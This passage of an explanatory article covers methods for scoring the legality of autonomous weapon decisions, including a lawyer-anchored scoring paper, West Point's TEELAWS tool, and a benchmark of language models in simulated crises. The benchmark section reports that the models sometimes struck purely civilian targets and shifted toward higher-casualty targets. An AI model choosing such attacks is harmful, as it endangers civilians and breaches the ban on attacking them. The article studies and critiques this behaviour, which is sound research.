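Lockheed Martin also holds an ASIMOV contract. Two of its engineers worked on another scoring method with Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives 0 to an illegal use of a weapon, 1 to minimal legal compliance "as defined by a JAG lawyer" (an American military lawyer), and higher scores to improvements over that baseline. It describes the method but reports no test results. The paper makes clear who draws the line between 0 and 1, but testers would still need to know whether another lawyer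 would draw it in the same place.

TEELAWS, software that cadets at the US Military Academy have worked on, gives a probability instead. According to West Point, it scores its statistical model's confidence that an action complies with the law and identifies the facts that most influence the score. The list of facts may be more useful to a tester than the score, because a confidence of 70 per cent could reflect uncertainty about how many people are in the apartment block or disagreement among the lawyers behind the model about what harm a launcher justifies.

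### Drinkall's benchmark of language models

Armed forces are also considering large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for planning attacks. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 30 simulated crises each. In every crisis, copies of one model played six invented countries over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, half of which were military strikes.

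All three models sometimes struck purely civilian targets. Gemini did so in 16.7 per cent of its simulations and LLaMA in 66.7 per cent. Such strikes break the ban on attacking civilians regardless of any advantage they bring, so the proportionality rule doesn't apply.

To measure tolerance of harm, Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a simulated casualty value, based on the average of three past attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a power station as 10, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

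That rise reflects a change in the mix of targets, not more deaths accepted for the same target, because each target's value is fixed. Seven strikes on power stations and three on railway stations average 16, while one on a power station and nine on railway stations average 28. The change still matters because the models moved towards targets where more civilians would probably die.

The measure omits most of what a proportionality test needs. It doesn't include military advantage, so destroying a railway station counts the same whether the station handles an army's ammunition or a few spare parts. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so an attack on the launcher beside the apartment block would not affect the average. The simulation also had no human players for comparison. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and presents the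 figures as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of civilian deaths.

As of late 2026, developers have replaced all three models, so the scores are a poor guide to the models an armed force would buy now. Researchers could repeat the test on current models using the published scenario and list of actions. They would learn more about proportionality from a new test that gave each military target a casualty estimate that varied with its surroundings, changed the value of each target during the crisis, and had officers play the same scenarios.
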